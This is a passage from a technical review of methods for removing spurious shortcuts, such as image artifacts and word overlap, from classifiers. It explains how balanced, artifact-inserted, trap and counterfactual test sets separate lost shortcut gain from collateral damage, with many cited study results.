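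The original gains almost nothing because its scores are too high for one stratum and too low for the other, and a single threshold can't fix both. A separate intercept for each stratum would fix both and raise the original to 80% too. But that is itself a correction, the one Kina and Petersen propose, and it would erase the difference the comparison is meant to measure. So the regression should not use information about which images have the artifact.

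*Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* has two baselines that estimate a separate offset for each shortcut value without using labels. One averages the model's log-probability for each class over the test examples with a given shortcut value and subtracts the average. The other estimates the offset by combining each shortcut value with an input that has no content, such as "N/A".

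Averaging over test examples works only if the classes are equally common at each shortcut value. On a balanced batch from the worked example, the average log-odds for images with the artifact is 2.2, and subtracting it gives the clean correction. On a shared-correlation batch the average is 3.3, because most of those images belong to class A. Subtracting 3.3 removes some of the evidence for class A along with the artifact's effect, so accuracy falls to 56.7% on aligned cases and rises to 93.5% on conflicting ones. Inputs without content don't have this problem because they contain no evidence to average.

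### Calibration in a study of sex and race

Parikh and colleagues, who found large AUROC losses on tabular data when they compared the two kinds of independence, also measured calibration in each demographic group. When base rates differ, a model can't satisfy full independence, where the scores have the same distribution in both groups, and also be calibrated in each group. Full independence gives both groups the same average predicted probability, while calibration requires each group's average to equal its own base rate.

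One of their datasets, Adult, contains census records of 48,842 people, and the task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. After the researchers deleted half of the high-earning women, 6% of women and 31% of men were high earners. An ordinary model had an AUROC of 0.89 and a gap of 0.32 between the two groups' recalibration intercepts. Full independence reduced AUROC to 0.79 and widened the gap to 2.12. This model's predictions were on average 12 points too high for women and 11 points too low for men.

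By itself, the wider gap doesn't show damage. In the worked example, a clean removal produces a gap of 4.4 on the shared-correlation test set, which is the difference between the two strata's base rates in log-odds. The same calculation for the study's data gives a predicted gap for each task:

| Task | Base rates in the two groups | Predicted gap after clean removal | Ordinary training | Independence within each class | Independence across all cases |
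|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 6% / 31% | 1.95 | 0.32 | 1.80 | 2.12 |
| Edema (X-ray) | 20.5% / 30.9% | 0.55 | 0.09 | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| Cardiomegaly (X-ray) | 8.5% / 16.0% | 0.72 | 0.19 | 0.74 | 0.96 |

(The study fixes the slope at 1 when it estimates these intercepts. Edema is fluid in the lungs and cardiomegaly an enlarged heart.)

Enforcing independence within each class, which a clean correction satisfies, produced gaps close to the predicted ones, and very close on the X-rays. Enforcing independence across all cases narrowed the gaps further on all seven of the study's tasks, as expected, because it has to push the two groups' scores together even where their labels differ.

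On Adult, the slopes give the clearest evidence of damage. Among women, the slope fell from 0.96 to 0.06, so the scores barely indicated which women had high incomes. To match the men's distribution, the method had to give high scores to many women with low incomes. Among men, the slope was 1.34, so the model had become underconfident about them. Damage can push the slope either way, depending on the group. When independence was required within each class, both slopes returned to about their values under ordinary training, and AUROC was 0.86.

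The choice of threshold also changed the apparent result. With the threshold that maximises the sum of the two class accuracies, full independence on Adult gave an accuracy of 69% and a gap of 0.40 between men's and women's error rates. With the usual threshold of 0.5, accuracy was 78% and the gap was only 0.06. The gap was smaller at 0.5 because the model predicted a high income for so few people that the groups had little room to differ, not because the model had become fairer.

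These results need care when applied to shortcuts, because the attributes are demographic, and Parikh and colleagues explicitly distinguish them from nuisance factors such as the scanner or the hospital. Women in the original Adult data were less likely than men to earn over $50,000 (11% against 30%). That difference was real in the population, although deleting records exaggerated it, so a model that ignores sex gives wrong probabilities for real people. In contrast, the difference in cancer rates between patched and unpatched lesions came from how researchers assembled the collection. For an artifact of that kind, the same intercept gap is expected when the shortcut has been successfully removed.

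### Few direct measurements

Very few studies measure calibration before and after *post-hoc* removal. Studies of projection and pruning mostly report accuracy, F1 or AUROC. Parikh and colleagues measured calibration for methods that learn a new representation, but for post-hoc erasure on the edema task they reported only AUROC and how easily a second model could recover the patient's sex. With LEACE, AUROC stayed at 0.84, but sex was as easy to recover as before, so measuring calibration there would have shown little about the effect of removal.

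A method described as calibration may also retrain part of the model. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) includes a step called "evidential calibration" that retrains the last layer with more weight on misclassified examples about which the model is uncertain. On chest X-rays with race and sex as the spurious attributes, average accuracy fell from 90.8% to 79.9% and worst-group accuracy rose from 22.0% to 73.6%. The retraining drew equal numbers of examples from each class, which alone would make the model predict the rarer class more often. These changes in accuracy could come from a moved threshold, a weaker shortcut or both. Comparing AUROC within each group of patients before and after retraining would help to tell these apart.

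## What does test data with the artifact balanced across classes show?

In a *balanced test set*, the artifact is equally frequent in every class. If the artifact is a patch beside a mole, the patch gives no information about the diagnosis, so a model that stops using it has no shortcut gain to lose. If a correction lowers accuracy on such data, the model has lost something else, such as real evidence, a well-placed threshold or a second shortcut. This test comes closest to measuring collateral damage directly, because the artifact-free subset leaves out every case with the artifact, and group accuracies need groups that an ordinary test set may not contain.

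Researchers balance the artifact across classes by reweighting real images, inserting the artifact into every image, removing it from every image, or generating a second version of each image meant to differ only in the artifact. Each method can change something besides the artifact, so the reliability of the result depends on how well researchers control for those other changes.

### Real images in equal groups

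The simplest way to balance the test data is to reweight the existing test set so that every group counts equally, as average-group accuracy does. All the images are real, so none look artificial, but small groups make the result imprecise. In the worked example, 1,000 shared-correlation images include only 100 conflicting ones. For the clean correction, the balanced accuracy estimated from all 1,000 is about as precise as an estimate from 360 images collected in equal groups. Reweighting also doesn't separate the artifact from features that occur with it, such as the younger age of the patients in the patched ISIC images.

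In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) controlled the groups from the start by building their own dataset, UrbanCars. Each picture combines a car, a background and a second object at the side, all cut from photographs. The task is to tell city cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. In the training data, the background matches the type of car 95% of the time, and so does the object (for example, a fire hydrant for city cars or a cow for country cars). In the test data, the background and the object each match half the time.

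The paper gives accuracy weighted to the training mix, which corresponds to a shared-correlation test set, and the gaps between this figure and the accuracy on cars with a mismatched background, object or both. Balanced accuracy follows from these numbers, so we can split each drop as before:

| Training method | Shared-correlation accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Total drop | Shortcut gain lost | Collateral damage |
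|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.6% | 74.1% | – | – | – |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 96.7% | 94.1% | 0.9 | 20.9 | −20.0 |
| Group DRO, both shortcuts labelled | 91.6% | 84.1% | 6.0 | 16.0 | −10.0 |
| SUBG, both shortcuts labelled | 71.1% | 68.3% | 26.5 | 20.7 | 5.8 |
| SUBG, only the object labelled | 93.1% | 63.9% | 4.5 | −5.7 | 10.2 |

Last Layer Ensemble, the paper's own method, trains a separate final layer on each kind of edited image, such as images with swapped backgrounds, and combines the layers' predictions. SUBG discards training images until all groups are the same size. With both shortcuts labelled, SUBG nearly eliminated the shortcut gain but also did real damage, probably because making the groups equal left only about 1% of the training images.

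When SUBG had labels only for the object, the network came to depend more on the background. A test set is balanced only for the artifacts its makers knew about, and a team that balanced only for the object would have missed this change. If the background still matched the car 95% of the time, accuracy on the team's test data would have risen from about 91% to 93%, while accuracy on the fully balanced data fell by ten points. Li and colleagues saw similar trade-offs with most of the methods they tried.

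### Inserting the artifact into every case

An *attacked test set*, which some papers call "poisoned", is test data with the artifact inserted into every case, so it is equally common in every class. Inserting the artifact also creates cases missing from the original collection, such as malignant lesions with a patch.

Anders and colleagues tested their corrections on handwritten digits. In the training data, blue appeared only on digits of one class, and the other digits were white. For testing, they coloured none, half or all of the digits blue. If the half is chosen at random, the colour is balanced across classes, and accuracy on that set should be the average of the accuracies on the other two. The uncoloured and fully coloured sets are therefore enough to calculate accuracy on balanced data without a third test.

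To illustrate the three rates, suppose the artifact in the worked example is rarer, appearing on 20% of class A images and 1% of class B images. The best classifier now adds 3.0 to the log-odds of A when the artifact is present and subtracts 0.2 when it is absent. The last column gives the false-positive rate for class A, the share of class B images that the model assigns to A.

| Model | Accuracy, inserted in none | Inserted in half | Inserted in all | False positives, none → all |
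|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.8% | 69.1% | 58.5% | 16.6% → 82.6% |
| Clean correction | 80.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% | 20.0% → 20.0% |
| Artifact removed, real evidence weakened | 65.3% | 65.3% | 65.3% | 34.7% → 34.7% |
| Real evidence destroyed, artifact kept | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 45.0% → 96.2% |

On a test set with the same correlation between artifact and class as the training data, the original model would score 81.8%, and accuracy would fall by only 1.8 points after the clean correction. Inserting the artifact into every test example makes the same shortcut lower accuracy by 21 points.

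A model can still rely on the artifact when its accuracy is the same on clean and attacked data. In the last row, the model's answers depend heavily on the artifact, but accuracy stays at 50% because the artifact corrects as many class A answers as it makes class B answers wrong. This reliance shows up in the false-positive rate. In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) measured both accuracy and false-positive rates on clean and attacked medical data. Their networks had to detect melanoma, digestive tract abnormalities and enlarged hearts from images, and heart disease from electrocardiograms. The researchers treated some natural artifacts and some they had inserted themselves, and they conclude that correction made the networks more robust.

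A comparison between clean and attacked data is also a good test of whether a more precise artifact direction does less harm. Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, start from the problem that directions for correlated concepts overlap. In portraits of celebrities, beards and neckties often occur together, so the direction estimated for one partly contains the other. Their method adjusts all the directions at once, adding to the usual objective a penalty

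α‖*CCᵀ* − *I*‖²,

where each row of *C* is one concept's direction and *I* is the identity matrix. The penalty is zero when all the directions have length one and are at right angles to each other. If α is too large, the directions become orthogonal but no longer point at their concepts, so the researchers also monitor how well each direction separates images with its concept from images without it.

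They then removed a shortcut, an inserted timestamp, using either ordinary or disentangled directions, and compared the results on clean and attacked images. They report that the disentangled directions suppressed the shortcut with less effect on correlated concepts. The clean images are essential because the penalty separates the timestamp only from labelled concepts, so a projection could still remove an unlabelled feature that the task needs.

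### An attacked set without a clean one

Bareeva and colleagues pasted a bright reflection onto every ISIC2019 test image and measured the same three networks that collapsed on artifact-free images, as described in the section on that subset. In the last two columns of the table below, the correction acts only when the network predicts a class associated with the artifact.

| Network | Attacked accuracy before | After plain projection | F1 before | F1 after plain projection | Accuracy, conditional projection | F1, conditional projection |
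|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 20.1% | 56.8% | 17.7 | 24.3 | 47.7% | 32.1 |
| ResNet18 | 50.1% | 45.1% | 50.2 | 14.4 | 59.5% | 52.4 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 57.9% | 51.7% | 57.1 | 8.5 | 65.7% | 53.0 |

Plain projection raised VGG16's accuracy on the attacked images by 37 points, to 56.8%, but lowered its accuracy on clean images by 16 points. Calling every lesion a mole would score about 52% on the attacked set, only about five points less. Bareeva and colleagues suggest that plain projection did well on this set because every image contained the artifact, so suppressing it everywhere was appropriate.

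After projection, EfficientNet-B0's accuracy was 51.5% on clean images and 51.7% on attacked ones. A perfect correction would also remove the gap between the two, but here it vanished only because the network gave nearly every image the same label. A correction has worked if attacked accuracy rises towards clean accuracy and clean accuracy holds up. The conditional projection came closest to this with ResNet18, whose clean accuracy stayed at 83.3%.

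### A watermark on every ImageNet image

Li and colleagues applied the same test to a shortcut that occurs naturally in ImageNet. Many training images of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters, probably because carton factories put their contact details on their pictures. None of the carton images in the validation set has one. The researchers overlaid a transparent watermark on all validation images to create ImageNet-W.

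Accuracy fell by 10.7 points on average across the models tested. ResNet-50 fell the most, from 76.1% to 49.4%. Accuracy on actual cartons rose by 26.7 points on average, which is good evidence that the models treat a watermark as a sign of a carton. Models with larger architectures or more training data mostly lost less, but all were affected.

The overall fall in accuracy is weaker evidence of that shortcut. For ResNet-50, the average probability of "carton" rose by 7.6 points, while accuracy fell by 26.7. If wrong carton predictions caused the whole fall, those predictions would have won with an average probability of 28% or less, which is possible but low. One version of CLIP lost 4.4 points of accuracy, although its average carton probability rose by just 0.01 points. The watermark sits at the centre of the picture, where the object usually is, so it may hide part of the object. It may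 also make the picture unfamiliar. Because the overall fall includes any other harm the watermark does, the carton class gives a cleaner measure of the shortcut.

Corrections aimed at the watermark did well on this test. Training a new last layer on images with random watermarks raised ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-W from 51.0% to 70.5% and changed clean accuracy by less than 0.1 points. Deng and colleagues also reported clean and watermarked accuracy side by side in their 2026 watermark experiment, described in the section on group accuracies.

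### When the pasted artifact is a poor copy

An inserted artifact may cover real evidence. Bareeva and colleagues found that their green box sometimes hid much of a bird's beak. Suppose that, in the worked example, the pasted artifact obscures part of the lesion and moves the class means of *x* from ±0.84 to ±0.60. The clean correction, which ignores the artifact completely, then scores 80% on clean images and 72.6% on attacked ones, so it wrongly appears to rely on the artifact. A team can check for this by pasting a neutral object of the same size in the same place, or by running the attacked set through a network trained without the artifact. Any accuracy that network loses comes from the pasting, not the shortcut.

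A badly pasted artifact can also have too little effect, if the network responds to real patches but not to crude copies. ImageNet-W seems to avoid this problem, because models reacted to the watermark even though its text differed from the text on the training images. For other artifacts it's hard to check. Bareeva and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the activation change caused by a pasted reflection and an estimated reflection direction. It was 0.469 when the direction was estimated from natural reflections and 0.617 when it was estimated from pasted ones. Much of this difference must come from comparing unpaired images, because the same comparison for the green box gave 0.563 and 0.824, even though the inserted box was identical in both sets of images. The lower similarity for natural reflections therefore doesn't show by itself that pasted reflections are unlike real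 ones.

A more serious problem arises when the correction and the test use the same copies of the artifact. Bareeva and colleagues estimated the reflection direction from pasted reflections and then tested it on images with pasted reflections. A second method from Anders and colleagues, A-ClArC, adds the artifact to training images of every class so that it stops predicting the label. The watermark training by Li and colleagues works in the same way. A model can pass a test on the same copies by learning to ignore the inserted artifact while still using the natural one. The remedy is to test on natural artifacts too, or at least on copies made by a different procedure.

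### Removing the artifact from every case

Editing the artifact out of every image also balances it across classes, because no class then contains it. Nauta and colleagues did this by painting skin over the artifact, but the painted area turned out to be a weak clue to the label. Editing every image the same way, whether or not it had the artifact, reduces this risk because traces of editing then can't predict the label.

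Bissoto, Barata and colleagues (2022), in *Artifact-based Domain Generalization of Skin Lesion Models*, apply this idea to test images only, using a procedure they call NoiseCrop. It outlines the lesion, replaces everything around it with random noise, and enlarges the lesion to fill the picture. On a test set where the artifacts pointed towards the wrong diagnosis, an ordinary network had an AUROC of 0.58. The same network reached more than 0.72 on the NoiseCrop versions of those images, so it must have learned useful features of the lesions that the artifacts had been overriding. This is strong evidence that damage did not cause the low score.

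NoiseCrop also removes the surrounding skin and the lesion's size, which a dermatologist might want to know. Bissoto and colleagues discard size on purpose, because photographers follow no standard scale. NoiseCrop leaves artifacts on top of the lesion in the picture. Pahde and colleagues point out that masking an artifact that overlaps the lesion may remove important information, and that some artifacts have no outline to mask, such as a slight colour shift from a particular scanner.

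Generative models can remove objects without leaving a hole. In *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026) trained one of these models to add or remove support devices, such as tubes, in chest X-rays. A separate classifier found the intended device status in 73% of the edited images. The classifier makes mistakes, especially on images taken from back to front, so the true success rate is uncertain. If a quarter of the devices did remain, the edited test set would be far from artifact-free.

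### Generated pairs

The last construction pairs each original image with a generated *counterfactual*, an image of the same patient that differs only in the artifact. Each case then appears once with the artifact and once without it, under the same label, so the pooled test set is balanced even if the artifact and label were strongly correlated in the originals. Comparing the model's answers within a pair also shows whether they depend on the artifact, because the rest of the image should stay the same.

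Xing and colleagues trained classifiers to detect effusion, or fluid around the lungs, using the direction of the X-ray beam as the shortcut. Standing patients usually have a PA image, in which the beam passes from back to front, and bedridden patients an AP image, from front to back. The researchers drew ten training sets from the same pool of patients, with the share of effusion cases assigned the PA view rising from 0.50 to 0.95, and trained a classifier on each with five-fold cross-validation. They then generated the opposite view of every test image and counted how often the prediction changed. The rate of changed predictions rose from 11% at the weakest correlation to 47% at the strongest, while AUROC on real images stayed between 0.72 and 0.84. When they instead flipped, shifted or recoloured the original images without changing the view, as a control, the rate stayed flat.

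A second experiment tested whether adding view-flipped images to the training data would help:

| Correlation level | Training | AUROC, originals | AUROC, counterfactuals | Predictions changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | Ordinary | 0.841 | 0.748 | 7.0% |
| 0.50 | With counterfactuals | 0.852 | 0.805 | 8.5% |
| 0.75 | Ordinary | 0.816 | 0.663 | 25.3% |
| 0.75 | With counterfactuals | 0.819 | 0.760 | 10.1% |
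| 0.95 | Ordinary | 0.703 | 0.531 | 59.3% |
| 0.95 | With counterfactuals | 0.712 | 0.683 | 11.5% |

With ordinary training, AUROC fell almost to chance on the counterfactuals and declined more slowly on the originals. The paper concludes that accuracy on real images doesn't reveal the shortcut. That needs qualifying, because the test images can't have fully shared the training correlation. At level 0.95, effusion occurs in 81% of the PA training images and 0.6% of the AP ones. On test data with the same make-up, predicting from the view alone would give an AUROC of 0.96, far above the reported 0.70. The fall from 0.84 to 0.70 on the originals was therefore already evidence of a problem.

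The AUROC on counterfactuals is also harder to interpret than the rate of changed predictions. If the originals were perfectly balanced, swapping every view would leave them balanced, and a perfect editor would leave the AUROC unchanged even for a model that relied heavily on the view. The lower figure must therefore reflect some remaining correlation in the originals, or signs of disease that the editing weakened. There is evidence for the second explanation. When a related version of the generator changed the view, a separate classifier found the original effusion status in only 73% of the images, compared with 81% to 83% when the edit changed the patient's apparent sex or age. Even at level 0.50, AUROC on the counterfactuals was 0.09 lower than on the originals. (The level is not quite free of correlation either: effusion occurs in 18% of its PA images and 10% of its AP images.)

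The rate of changed predictions is also an imperfect measure, because it depends on how close the scores are to the threshold. At level 0.50, duplicating under-represented combinations of view and disease raised the rate from 7% to 21%, although AUROC on the counterfactuals fell only from 0.748 to 0.721. Duplication probably moved more scores close to 0.5, where a small change is enough to flip the prediction.

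According to the paper's appendix, Xing and colleagues used one version of their generator to make the training images and another to make the test images. With a single generator, a classifier could learn to fit that generator's particular edits and appear robust without being robust. The precaution is sensible but incomplete, because both versions seem to build on the same pretrained model and may leave some of the same traces. Also, according to the main text, the training images came from the same version as the test images.

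### Trap sets reverse the correlation

In a *trap set*, the artifact points towards the wrong label more often than the right one. Bissoto and colleagues built trap sets for melanoma with seven artifacts, including dark corners, rulers, hair and ink. A setting from 0 to 1 controls how strongly the artifacts correlate with the diagnosis in training and how strongly that correlation reverses in testing. At 1, the correlation between rulers and melanoma was +0.35 in training and −0.34 in testing. The researchers trained each method ten times.

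On the hardest trap set, ordinary training reached an AUROC of 0.58, compared with 0.68 for group DRO and 0.74 for group DRO with NoiseCrop. When the bias was low, group DRO did worse than ordinary training. Bissoto and colleagues suggest that such a loss may be illusory, since using a bias improves results on data that share it. That is plausible for the low-bias test sets, but they had no balanced set to check this on, so they can't rule out some damage.

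The trap was weaker for some artifacts than for others. The correlation for gel bubbles barely changed between training and testing. Patches were correlated with benign lesions in both sets (−0.06 in training and −0.32 in testing), so relying on them could have helped a model on this test.

A trap set penalises any use of the shortcut, which makes it a sensitive alarm, but it also rewards models that use the artifact backwards. In the worked example, a trap set with only 10% aligned cases gives these results:

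| Model | Trap set | Balanced test set |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 38.8% | 65.3% |
| Clean correction | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| Answers independent of the artifact across all cases | 90.2% | 74.5% |

The over-corrected model scores ten points higher than the clean model on the trap set but more than five points lower on the balanced set, so a team that chose corrections by trap accuracy would pick the wrong model.

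The remedy is to average accuracy on the trap set with accuracy on a test set where the correlation is equally strong in the normal direction. If both sets have the same mix of classes, this average is the balanced accuracy. *Towards Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients* (Penzel and Denzler, 2025) provides data for checking this on real networks. Penzel and Denzler edited photographs of cats and dogs so that in one version all cats were dark and all dogs light, and in another the reverse, and kept the original photographs as an unbiased version. A network trained on dark cats scored 93.9% on the matching test images and 45.8% on the reversed ones, an average of 69.9%, and it scored 69.4% on the unbiased images. For the network trained on dark dogs, the average was 70.6% and the unbiased accuracy was 70.9%.

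Both biased networks gained 22 to 25 points from the shortcut. The network trained on unbiased photographs scored between 89% and 93% on all three versions, which suggests that the editing itself did little to reduce accuracy.

### A balanced-accuracy score for feature deletion

Research on language models uses a balanced test to judge sparse autoencoders. The idea is that if an autoencoder has put gender and profession into separate features, one can delete gender from a classifier without hurting its ability to recognise professions. The score comes from *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024), and the benchmark collection *SAEBench* (2025) automates it under the name spurious correlation removal:

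1. Train a classifier for profession on biographies in which profession and gender go together, so that it learns to use both.

2. Train a second classifier to predict gender, and rank the autoencoder's features by how much they contribute to its predictions.

3. Set the top *n* of these features to zero in the input to the profession classifier.

4. Measure how well that classifier now recognises professions on held-out data. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, specify that these data are balanced.

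With accuracies *A*, the score, which *AbsTopK* also uses, is

*S* = (*A*abl − *A*base) / (*A*oracle − *A*base),

where *A*abl is the accuracy after deletion, *A*base the accuracy before it, and *A*oracle the accuracy of a classifier trained directly on the intended concept.

All three accuracies have to come from balanced data. If *A*base came from the shared-correlation test set, the clean correction in the worked example would still score (80 − 91.8)/(80 − 91.8) = 1, but the correction that destroys the real evidence would score (50 − 91.8)/(80 − 91.8) = 3.5 and look much better.

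*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) found low scores for a widely used autoencoder with about 16,000 features for the language model Gemma 2 2B. The average score was 0.045 when the test deleted two features, 0.121 for ten and 0.241 for 500. The standard deviations were 0.005 to 0.007, so the measurement is fairly stable at a fixed setting, but the result for 500 features differed by 0.042 from the officially published one.

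A score of 0.24 can mean that most of the shortcut is still there, or that deletion removed it along with much of the evidence for profession. The formula uses only the net change in accuracy, so it can't distinguish these cases. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (Gupte, Zhang and Khalili, 2026) describes targeted probe perturbation, which helps detect the second case by deleting the features for one class and checking that accuracy falls only for that class. If accuracy also falls on unrelated classes, the deletion is doing damage. To find out whether gender still affects the answers, one would have to compare accuracy on the aligned and conflicting biographies within the balanced set, because a single score doesn't separate them.

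## Does the size of the drop show whether the shortcut is gone?

A small drop in accuracy doesn't prove that a correction worked, because a correction that does nothing to the model causes no drop at all. In the worked example, the drop also isn't proportional to how much of the shortcut the correction removes. Suppose a correction halves the artifact's contribution to the log-odds, from ±2.2 to ±1.1, and leaves the real evidence unchanged.

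| Artifact's contribution | Shared-correlation test set | Balanced test set | Aligned cases | Conflicting cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±2.2 (original) | 91.8% | 65.3% | 98.4% | 32.1% |
| ±1.1 | 89.7% | 75.4% | 93.2% | 57.5% |
| 0 (clean correction) | 80.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% |

Removing half of the artifact's influence lowers accuracy by 2.1 points, and removing the rest lowers it by another 9.7. The first drop is smaller because the original rule is the best one for data with the training correlation, and small departures from the best rule reduce accuracy very little. A team that saw a drop of 2.1 points might conclude that the artifact no longer mattered, although accuracy would still be 36 points higher on aligned cases than on conflicting ones.

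### A pruned network that stayed sensitive

*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* corrected a network that separates melanoma from other skin lesions in ISIC2019. It set 40 of the 512 units in the network's second-to-last layer to zero because they responded to artifacts such as red skin, rulers and band-aids. Accuracy on artifact-free test images rose slightly, with melanoma accuracy increasing from 71.4% to 72.8%.

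The researchers then pasted rulers and band-aids cut from other photographs into the test images, and imitated red skin by blending each image with 30% of a uniform reddish colour. The pruned network was only slightly less sensitive to these changes than the original, and the red tint still lowered its accuracy on lesions other than melanoma by more than 20 points. Pruning probably helped so little because the other 472 units still carried some of the same information. A network retrained with artifacts overlaid at random on its training images became much less sensitive to all three changes, though some of that advantage may come from training on pasted artifacts.

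The result for the red tint is odd, however, because the original network used red skin as a sign of "not melanoma". Adding red should have made it more accurate on non-melanoma lesions. The tint also changes the colour of the lesion itself, which doctors use in diagnosis. This may explain much of the 20-point loss, so the loss is a poor measure of the shortcut that the pruning targeted. The rulers and band-aids are better evidence, and pruning did little about those either.

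### Accuracy kept, bias still readable

Researchers who work on language have argued about whether a correction needs to cost any accuracy at all. Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Mind the Trade-off*, proposed a method called confidence regularization:

1. Train a "teacher" model in the ordinary way and record the probability *p* that it gives to each label of each training example.

2. Train a weak, biased model on shortcut features alone, such as how many words two sentences share. Call the probability it gives to the correct label β.

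3. Raise each of the teacher's probabilities to the power 1 − β, and rescale them to add up to one.

4. Train a new model of the same kind to reproduce these softened probabilities.

If the teacher gives the three labels 90%, 5% and 5%, and the biased model gives the correct label 80% (β = 0.8), the new targets are 47%, 26% and 26%. The new model therefore learns to be less confident on examples that the shortcut solves more easily. As long as β is below 1, the softening never changes which label is most likely, so the new model still learns the teacher's answers, which helps explain why accuracy holds up.

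On MNLI, the dataset of sentence pairs described earlier, BERT scored 84.3% both before and after the correction. On HANS, a challenge set in which the two sentences in each pair share most of their words whether or not one implies the other, accuracy rose from 61.1% to 69.1%, where chance is 50%. The paper's text reports this gain as 7 points.

Utama and colleagues also tested product of experts, the approach He and colleagues used in DRiFt. It reached almost the same accuracy on HANS, 69.2%, but lost 1.6 points on the MNLI test set. When they added the biased model's scores back in, accuracy on MNLI recovered and performance on HANS became poor again. This suggests that most of the 1.6 points had come from the shortcut, since adding a shortcut back would not normally repair destroyed features.

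When accuracy doesn't drop, a gain from training on the teacher's probabilities may be offsetting a loss from softening them. Training a new model on the unsoftened probabilities raised MNLI accuracy to 84.6% and HANS accuracy to 64.4%. Softening lowered MNLI accuracy by 0.3 points compared with that model, which is about as much as accuracy varies between training runs.

Confidence regularization lowered accuracy more on Quora question pairs than on MNLI, yet more of the shortcut remained. The Quora task is to spot duplicate questions, and word overlap alone solves almost 80% of the training examples. Accuracy on duplicates fell from 88.4% to 85.0%. On a challenge set of non-duplicates with many shared words, accuracy rose only from 9.8% to 19.8%, so the model still called four in five of them duplicates.

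Lyu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Feature-Level Debiased Natural Language Understanding*, examined what such methods leave inside the network. They trained a *probe*, a small classifier that reads the network's activations, to detect whether an example contains a shortcut feature. They report the probe's accuracy and a compression score, which is the length of a code for the probe's labels without the activations divided by its length with them. A higher compression score means the feature is easier to extract. The last two columns are for word overlap.

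| Method | MNLI | HANS | Compression score | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 84.2% | 61.2% | 3.29 | 88.8% |
| Product of experts | 81.6% | 67.3% | 3.68 | 92.4% |
| Confidence regularization | 84.2% | 64.9% | 4.34 | 93.3% |
| DCT | 84.2% | 68.3% | 2.79 | 85.4% |

DCT, the paper's own method, pulls together training examples of the same class that differ in their shortcut features and pushes apart examples of different classes that share them. Confidence regularization had the highest compression score in all seven comparisons, which covered three datasets and up to three shortcut features per dataset, and the highest probe accuracy in five. Its gain on HANS was 3.7 points, less than half of what Utama and colleagues found, but Lyu and colleagues used a small general language model as the biased model instead of one built on word overlap.

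A probe can extract a feature that doesn't affect the model's answers. In the worked example, setting the last layer's weight on the artifact to zero would make the model ignore it completely, but a probe on the layer below would still detect it perfectly. Confidence regularization even encourages a network to represent the shortcut clearly, because the network must recognise overlapping sentences to lower its confidence on them. In the table, product of experts made word overlap easier to extract than in ordinary BERT and still did better on HANS. The probe results show that these methods did not delete the shortcut, but measuring how much it still affects the answers requires tests that break the correlation, such as HANS.

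### Removing a feature the model did not use

If a model never used a feature, removing that feature loses no shortcut gain. By the identity for splitting a drop, the whole drop is then collateral damage. This makes unused features a good *negative control*, a test in which a sound treatment should have no effect. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) ran such a test in *UNMASK* on a BERT model they had trained to classify IMDB film reviews as positive or negative.

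The researchers had a language model propose surface patterns, such as "contains *superb*, *excellent* or *wonderful*", each written as a short program that can check any text. They kept the patterns that were statistically associated with a label. A language model then rewrote texts to remove each pattern while keeping the meaning, and the researchers measured how far BERT's probability for the associated label fell. For the eight IMDB patterns with enough examples to test, removal changed the probability by 0.7 percentage points on average, and none of the changes was statistically significant.

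Ravuru and Srivastava applied eight corrections to these eight patterns anyway. Seven of the corrections kept accuracy on IMDB within half a point of the original. The table shows three of the eight corrections, with results on three other sentiment datasets.

| Correction | IMDB | SST-2 | Yelp | TweetEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.1% | 87.8% | 91.4% | 79.0% |
| Deep feature reweighting | 91.9% | 89.0% | 90.7% | 75.3% |
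| SCER | 92.0% | 87.6% | 91.8% | 80.1% |
| LEACE | 72.2% | 84.2% | 79.9% | 62.8% |

LEACE, which erases every linear trace of a concept from the activations, lowered accuracy by 19.9 points on IMDB and also lowered it on all the other datasets. If we took that drop as lost shortcut gain, we would conclude that BERT had relied heavily on these patterns. Deep feature reweighting looks harmless on IMDB but lowered accuracy by 3.7 points on TweetEval, so a correction can also do harm that barely shows on the ordinary test set. All these figures come from one training run of one model, so the 3.7-point drop could be chance, but the loss from LEACE is far too large for that.

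The control has a weakness because its patterns are sentiment words and the task is to classify sentiment. The rewriting step kept each review's meaning, so a review that lost "superb" presumably gained some other word of praise. The test showed that BERT doesn't depend on those particular words. LEACE removed everything in the activations that varied linearly with those words, which probably included much of the difference between praise and criticism. Losing that difference is real damage, but LEACE might do less harm when it removes a feature unrelated to the label.

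Failing to detect that a model uses a feature also doesn't show that the model ignores it. In the same paper's tests on MNLI, the pattern of "always" or "every" in one sentence and "never" or "no" in the other counted as unused because its effect was not significant. Yet removing it lowered the probability of "contradiction" by 7.4 points, almost as much as the 7.9 for ordinary negation words, which counted as used. The test had only 27 pairs of texts, and the researchers estimated that it had a 34% chance of detecting an effect of the observed size.

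LEACE did no better when the model actually used the shortcuts. BERT trained on MNLI used nine of the ten patterns found in that dataset, and LEACE lowered its MNLI accuracy by about 15 points. The researchers call LEACE ineffective on this model. A variant of product of experts raised accuracy on HANS by 12.6 points and lowered accuracy on MNLI by no more than 1.2 points.

### When removal makes a clean model worse

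Some removal methods can make a model depend on a feature it had ignored. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) studied null-space projection, which repeatedly trains a linear probe to predict the unwanted concept and projects the probe's direction out of the activations.

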